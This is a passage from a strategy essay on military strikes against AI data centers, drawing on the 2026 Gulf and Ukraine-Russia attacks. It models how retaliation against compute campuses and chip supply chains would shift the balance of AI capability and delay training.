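The Gulf strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing for more than 24 hours. The effects stayed mostly local because Amazon can shift work between data centers. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology whom Chan quotes, said that losing one data center would matter little to Amazon, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the remaining work.

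The Russian company Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers and was unprepared when Ukraine hit three in four days. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes failures of payment services, news sites and apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Backup plans that assume one failure at a time would be similarly inadequate for a strike on four AI campuses.

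Ukraine's losses were lighter. Attacks on September 23 cut off about 100,000 households from the internet, according to a Ukrainian ministry figure in Nelon (2026), *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*. Two days later, Russia damaged a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the company Cosmonova had to shut down its data center after a strike the next day, and that several television channels went off the air.

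Ukraine also keeps critical data on servers in allied countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) names this as a reason Russia was so exposed. Attacks on data centers therefore hurt Russia much more than Ukraine.

Backup copies mattered in the Gulf too. Amazon said in September that it could not restore access to the data at two of its three damaged sites. Some customers lost their data permanently, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

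### Repair times

More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had given no date for finishing repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Drones carrying small explosive charges did the confirmed damage. A nuclear explosion would leave little to repair, so replacing a destroyed campus would probably take longer than six months. The comparison is imperfect because fighting resumed in July and Amazon had little reason to rush expensive equipment into a war zone. A government rebuilding its main AI campuses would spend much more to save time, though it would also have to consider the risk of a second strike.

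Yandex's repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, and some experts think the wider damage in Russia could take years to repair. Chips are a large part of the problem. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model, and sanctions force Russian buyers to import such chips through middlemen at high prices. As of mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether any supercomputers were damaged.

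The formula for lost computing, *s* × *T* / 2, shows why that matters. Suppose that Yandex lost half its compute, in line with three sites out of six, and needs 12 months to replace it. It would lose

0.5 × 12 / 2 = 3 months

of its normal computing. If Ukraine destroyed all three supercomputers, the share of AI training capacity lost would be close to 100%, and over the same period Yandex would lose about six months of AI training. With a replacement time of 24 months, this would rise to about 12. Counting the buildings that are still standing could therefore make the damage to an AI project look much smaller than it is.

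These facilities were small by American standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga site's power at 63 megawatts. The planned complex in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate would need 5,000 megawatts, about 80 times as much.

### How the attacked governments responded

The United States was already bombing Iran when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers, so it is hard to identify a response to that attack in particular. When American strikes resumed in July, the military said they were meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. Amazon told its customers to move their work elsewhere.

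The strikes set back the UAE's plan to become a center for AI, after it had spent years persuading Washington to sell it advanced chips. By mid-September OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex, where it had been expected to take a fifth of the capacity. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that companies still determined to build in the region might need missile defenses for their data centers.

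Russia responded mainly by trying to protect what it had left. Its digital ministry held talks with the military about defending data centers. A decree Putin had issued in August already allowed the state to take over management of poorly protected facilities. Putin met senior officials and Sberbank's chief executive on October 14 to discuss information security, though the Kremlin denied that the attacks had prompted the meeting. Russia also kept up its conventional attacks on Ukraine.

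Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and its written policy gave it little basis for using them over an attack on a commercial data center. In November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) notes that he also called for replies in proportion to the actual damage. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Medvedev wrote that Russia had so far seen no "direct need" for nuclear weapons, and his threat was meant to make Western governments stop Ukraine's strikes on Russian territory. His reported remarks did not single out data centers.

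### From drones to nuclear warheads

We can infer little from the Gulf attacks about how the United States would respond to a strike at home. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it hit ordinary cloud sites owned by an American company in two other countries. The Russian case is closer because Russia is a nuclear power and Ukraine hit its AI training sites on Russian soil, to which Russia responded with conventional weapons.

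But Russia did not have to fear that a nuclear attack would follow, just as it did not when Ukraine hit its radars and bombers. Ukraine is also not competing to build the most advanced AI, so a year's delay at Yandex would not give it a decisive advantage. Sberbank itself estimates that Russian models were already up to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. Neither reason for calm would hold if the United States and China attacked each other.

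The wars also make a nuclear strike on AI facilities harder to explain. In four days, using only drones, Ukraine hit the three sites that house all of Yandex's working supercomputers. Drones would not fully solve the problem Mazarr raises, that there are too many targets for conventional weapons, because the United States has far more AI sites and China is much farther from them than Ukraine is from Russia's. But drones might still be enough for four campuses, particularly if the attacker smuggled them into the country, as Ukraine did to attack Russian bombers in 2025. A government that lost four campuses to nuclear warheads would ask why its rival had not tried drones first, and might conclude that the rival wanted to frighten it as well as slow down its AI.

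A nuclear warhead would also damage more of the surrounding area than a drone does. The Balakovo data center is close to the nuclear power plant that supplies it, but neither that plant nor a nearby hydroelectric station reported damage from Ukraine's attack. A nuclear explosion at the data center might have wrecked the power plant and spread radioactive material from its reactors. Russia would then have been responding to a nuclear disaster as well as the loss of a data center.

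## What retaliation in kind would achieve

Ukraine answered attacks on its data centers by hitting Russian ones, and a government that had lost four AI campuses to nuclear warheads might want to do the same. Retaliation in kind would punish the attacker and erase some of the computing advantage it had gained. It would also set a limit the attacker could easily recognize, as Iran did by matching the number of American bombs, and leave the attacker with something to lose, which matters in Powell's model of limited retaliation.

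These aims call for different replies. One warhead on the attacker's best-known campus might be punishment enough. Answering four warheads with four would set the clearest limit. Restoring the balance of compute could take only one warhead or many more than four, depending on how much compute each country had and how many campuses it was spread across.

### Why the threat of a matched reply may not deter

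In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller doubts that a government could prevent a strike by threatening to answer it in kind. An attack on AI facilities would probably involve missiles, hackers or saboteurs, so the defender would have no invading army to destroy. It would have to threaten the attacker's own country with more than tit-for-tat damage to its AI industry. A state that is losing the race, Mueller writes, might be quite willing to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". Such a state expects to come second anyway, so it gives up little by sacrificing its own project.

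Mueller notes that a threat to respond with something different and worse may be harder to believe if the attacker doubts that the defender would risk the escalation. He also thinks that some attacks on AI would be too small or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. Four nuclear explosions would be far above that threshold, even if, as he suggests, the government under attack may not know in advance where it lies.

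After a strike, the victim has to decide what a reply would still gain. Mueller, writing about deterrence, mostly of non-nuclear attacks, points out that some threats are easy to believe because carrying them out would be in the victim's interest. A threat to destroy the attacker's data centers might be one of these if the data centers were about to give the attacker a decisive advantage and a few warheads could destroy enough of them.

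### How much compute each country has, and where

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, or five to one. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China has fallen further behind. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that figures for China are lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of its systems.

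The largest American campuses are also much bigger than the largest Chinese ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's campus at Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. If each country destroyed the other's campus with one warhead, the United States would lose about 14 times as much compute as China, which is close to Mueller's trade of a rook for a queen.

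But neither country keeps most of its compute at four campuses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If China has 10% of that, four campuses the size of Horinger would hold about 19% of its compute. The share would be smaller today because the total has grown since. In September 2026, the 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Even if all 86 were American, destroying them all would remove only about three-fifths of American compute.

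Some of each country's compute is also outside its borders. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they run data centers on several continents. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit this. A strike on China would not damage those chips, but their owners could cut off Chinese customers within hours.

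China would find it easier than the United States to work out a proportionate reply. Its planners could locate American campuses using permits and satellite images. American planners would know much less about China's compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of it. Estimates of the amount smuggled through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and smugglers have good reason to hide where the chips go.

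### A worked exchange

The numbers in this example are invented, though they start from the older five-to-one ratio. The leader has 75 units of compute on 15 campuses, with five units on each, and the rival has 15 units on five campuses, with three on each. Each warhead destroys one campus.

| What happens | Leader's compute | Rival's compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any strike | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
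| **The leader strikes first**, hitting four campuses | 75 | 3 | 25 to 1 |
| The rival hits four in reply | 55 | 3 | about 18 to 1 |
| The rival hits 12 in reply | 15 | 3 | 5 to 1 |
| **The rival strikes first**, hitting four campuses | 55 | 15 | about 3.7 to 1 |
| The leader hits one in reply | 55 | 12 | about 4.6 to 1 |
| The leader hits two in reply | 55 | 9 | about 6.1 to 1 |
| The leader hits four in reply | 55 | 3 | about 18 to 1 |

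If the leader strikes first, a campus-for-campus reply leaves the rival much further behind than before the war, because the rival has lost 80% of its compute and the leader only 27%. To restore the old ratio, the rival would have to destroy 12 of the leader's 15 campuses, three times as many as it lost. The leader would probably see 12 warheads as a major escalation, while the rival could truthfully say it had inflicted the same percentage loss it had suffered.

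"Equal" could also mean an equal amount of compute. The rival lost 12 units of compute, about as much as between two and three of the leader's campuses hold. A reply of two, three, four or 12 warheads could therefore be called equal. India and Pakistan disagreed about proportion after a few days of conventional strikes, and these two governments would have to agree on what to count during a nuclear war.

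If the rival strikes first, the leader can roughly restore the prewar balance with one warhead. Destroying one campus would leave its relative position slightly worse than before the war, and destroying a second would make it slightly better. If the leader instead destroyed as many campuses as it had lost, its advantage would rise from 5 to 1 before the war to about 18 to 1. The leader could call this restraint because it had used no more warheads than the rival. But the rival would have lost most of its AI industry and might conclude that the leader was using the war to win the race.

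A rival that cares about the ratio should therefore fear a campus-for-campus reply, which would leave it far worse off than if it had never attacked. This is consistent with Mueller's rook-for-queen trade, which involves a state that cares more about stopping the leader than about its own position. The leader is down to 55 units whether or not it replies, so if the rival's only aim was to slow the leader down, destroying the rival's campuses would not undo that.

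### How long a reply would delay the attacker

A victim that fears what the attacker's AI will soon be able to do may care less about the ratio than about time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader has struck first and is now training a system that would give it a decisive advantage. The training needs 900 unit-months of computing. With all 75 units working on it, that takes

900 / 75 = 12 months

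With 55 units it takes 16.4 months, and with 15 units it takes 60. On these figures, destroying 12 campuses would give the victim about 44 more months.

But the leader would not stop buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that the leader's total compute would have grown at the same rate, and that all the chips it had expected still arrive and have somewhere to run. After *t* months it would then have

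75 × 2.5^(t/12) − the compute it lost

Adding this up month by month until it reaches 900 gives the last column of the table.

| Campuses destroyed | Compute left at the start | Time to finish with no new chips | Time to finish if chips keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 4 | 55 | 16.4 months | 9.8 months |
| 12 | 15 | 60 months | 13.1 months |

If chips keep arriving, a four-warhead reply delays the leader by only about five or six weeks, and a twelve-warhead reply by less than five months. The delays might be longer, since investors could hesitate to fund new campuses during a nuclear war and builders could refuse to work on them.

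The delays might also be shorter. The example assumes that the project was using all of the leader's chips, but most countries use many of theirs to run chatbots and other commercial services. If the project needed only 25 of the 75 units, the leader could lose four campuses and still supply it fully by taking chips from other users. The reply would then hurt the leader's economy but delay the project only by the time needed to move the work and redo any progress lost at the destroyed campuses.

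The same calculation gives a different result for the victim's own losses. Before the strike, the victim would have needed about 22 months to train the same system, assuming its compute was growing at the same rate. After losing four of its five campuses, it would need about 26. It would still be behind, as it was before, but the strike would have delayed it by only about three months, provided its chip supply survived.

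### The chip supply as a target

These delays would be much longer if no new chips arrived, so a victim might consider attacking the plants that make them. Cutting off the leader's chip supply alone would lengthen its training time from 8.5 months to 12. Destroying 12 campuses as well would lengthen it to 60 months.

The AI chip supply chain runs through several countries. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the smallest features on those chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The United States and China also have plants, some in or near large cities.

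| Target | Governments likely to be drawn in | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's plants in Taiwan | Taiwan, and perhaps the United States and Japan | The United States, though China would lose imported and smuggled chips |
| ASML in the Netherlands | All of NATO, including three nuclear powers | Anyone building or upgrading a chip plant |
| Memory plants in South Korea | South Korea and its ally the United States | American chip companies, and China to a lesser extent |
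| SMIC's plants in Beijing and Shanghai | None beyond the two at war | China |
| TSMC's plants in Arizona | None beyond the two at war | The United States |

China would have the stronger motive to attack the foreign plants, since most of their advanced chips go to American companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes TSMC as within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. But China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so a nuclear attack there would kill people it calls Chinese citizens and destroy plants it might hope to control one day. China has also pledged not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, which covers South Korea and the Netherlands.

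An attack on either country would also make the war harder to contain. China would be answering an American strike by attacking a state that had not fired at it, and the United States has treaties to defend both countries. France and Britain would have to respond to an attack on a NATO ally. Most of these states would have no reason to accept a limit of "AI facilities only", because they would also lose chips they need for phones, cars and hospital equipment.

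China would also hurt itself. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Its own AI chips can't yet replace foreign ones, since Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. But Chinese memory production is growing, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. An attack on South Korea would therefore hurt China less in 2028 than in 2026.

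In the worked example, a rival that replied by destroying the shared chip supply would stay far behind for a long time unless it also destroyed most of the leader's campuses. With three units left and no new chips, it would need 300 months, or 25 years, to train the system that it could otherwise have trained in about 26 months. If its domestic plants survived and added four units a year, it would need three years to get back to 15 units and 18 years to reach the leader's 75.

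The United States would have little reason to attack Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, whose companies supply its AI industry. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition of countries could match China's industrial scale, so the United States would need these partners even more after losing campuses. It might instead consider attacking China's chip plants. Once the war had cut off imports, those plants would be China's main source of new chips, and destroying them could slow its AI more than destroying data centers would. But in the CSIS war games on Taiwan, every American attack on targets inside Chinese cities led to all-out nuclear war.

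Attacks on the chip supply also work slowly. They prevent new chips from being made but leave every installed chip running. If the attacker already has enough compute to finish its project within months, the loss of a chip plant will come too late to matter.

### Other ways to reply

The victim could also respond without destroying any of the attacker's AI facilities. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, identifies the lack of an American strategy for deterring attacks on AI as a significant gap. It recommends that the government commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The government would write a detailed, largely secret plan to guide officials and publish a shorter, deliberately vague statement.

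Withholding chips from China in response could do a good deal of damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the United States had been allowing such sales, stopping them might slow Chinese AI more than destroying four campuses would. China has no comparable leverage over American AI. It could restrict exports of rare earth metals, but American buyers could eventually find other suppliers. Still, a president would have trouble persuading the public that export controls were an adequate answer to a nuclear attack.

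A conventional attack on the attacker's campuses would match the original strike's targets without using nuclear weapons. The same calculation would apply, because destroying four campuses removes the same compute whatever the weapon. A conventional attack would kill fewer people and could spare a nearby power plant or command post. Campuses beyond the range of most conventional missiles would be hard to reach. Smuggled drones could reach them, but a government that had not prepared the drones in advance might need months.

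Cyberattacks could temporarily shut down cooling or corrupt a training run, and the damage might be reversible. Stealing the attacker's models might help the victim more. Mueller suggests that a country content to follow the leader would put espionage ahead of preventive attack, and a victim with only a few campuses left would be in a similar position. The victim could run a stolen model on far fewer chips than it would need to train one. But theft works best in secret, so it would do little to show the public or the attacker that the government had responded.

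Powell's model supports nuclear strikes on military targets, and a strike on a few warships or a remote air base could avoid cities. But such a strike would not change the balance of compute, and the attacker might mistake it for the start of a disarming attack.

The victim could also wait. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that a nuclear state can counter coercion over something important enough "with nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". If he is right, a victim with a secure second-strike force doesn't need to restore the balance of compute immediately. It can hold its nuclear weapons in reserve until the attacker tries to use its AI advantage, then threaten to use a few of them. Waiting would not help a government that feared an AI beyond anyone's control, or one that expected the attacker's AI to find and destroy its submarines first.

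These replies would probably work better together. A president might cut off chip exports, have the intelligence services steal what they could and prepare a conventional strike, while announcing that any further nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response. Mazarr similarly recommends being able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished.

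### What spare capacity would change

To nuclear planners, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it and deciding afterwards how to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their Rideout strategy, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy relies largely on resilience and does not try to slow AI development. Mazarr compares AI with nuclear forces more directly, treating dispersed and redundant AI facilities as part of an equivalent to a secure second-strike force.

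Suppose the rival in the worked exchange has spread its 15 units over 15 campuses instead of five. Four warheads now destroy four units instead of 12, and the leader's advantage rises from 5 to 1 to only about 6.8 to 1. If the rival then hits four of the leader's campuses, the leader has 55 units and the rival 11, which returns the ratio to exactly 5 to 1. When both sides have the same number of campuses, a reply in kind is also proportionate, so the two governments have less to disagree about.

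The rival would also have less need to reply quickly, because it would still have nearly three-quarters of its compute. But this resilience would do little to weaken its other motives for retaliating. The public might still demand punishment, and leaders might still think that failing to respond would invite another attack. A government that had lost little compute might even feel freer to retaliate, because it would have more left to continue the race with.

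Spare capacity is expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, and an idle copy of it would soon be obsolete. It would be cheaper to plan in advance which commercial users would give up their chips in an emergency. Mueller notes that a state must pay for most defensive measures before it knows whether an attack will come, and that protecting only some facilities may help little, because an attacker can choose the others. But unlike new missiles, most of these measures give a rival no new reason to feel threatened.

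Companies may resist siting and hardening rules anyway. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of data centers to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. A rule that made developers wait for a safer site or a hardened building could easily delay them that long.

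Allies cannot yet provide much backup. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. A new site would take about two years from approval to running chips in the United States and three and a half in Germany.

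Resilience could also change how an attacker tries to stop a project. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would rest on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. A state that protects its projects against hackers would therefore also need to disperse them, because a rival that could no longer sabotage a few large campuses might decide to bomb them.

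So far the industry is building larger sites. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The number of sites is growing too, so four campuses may not hold a larger share of a country's compute than before. But the largest sites are becoming more valuable targets, and a government that lost one would find it harder to wait before responding.
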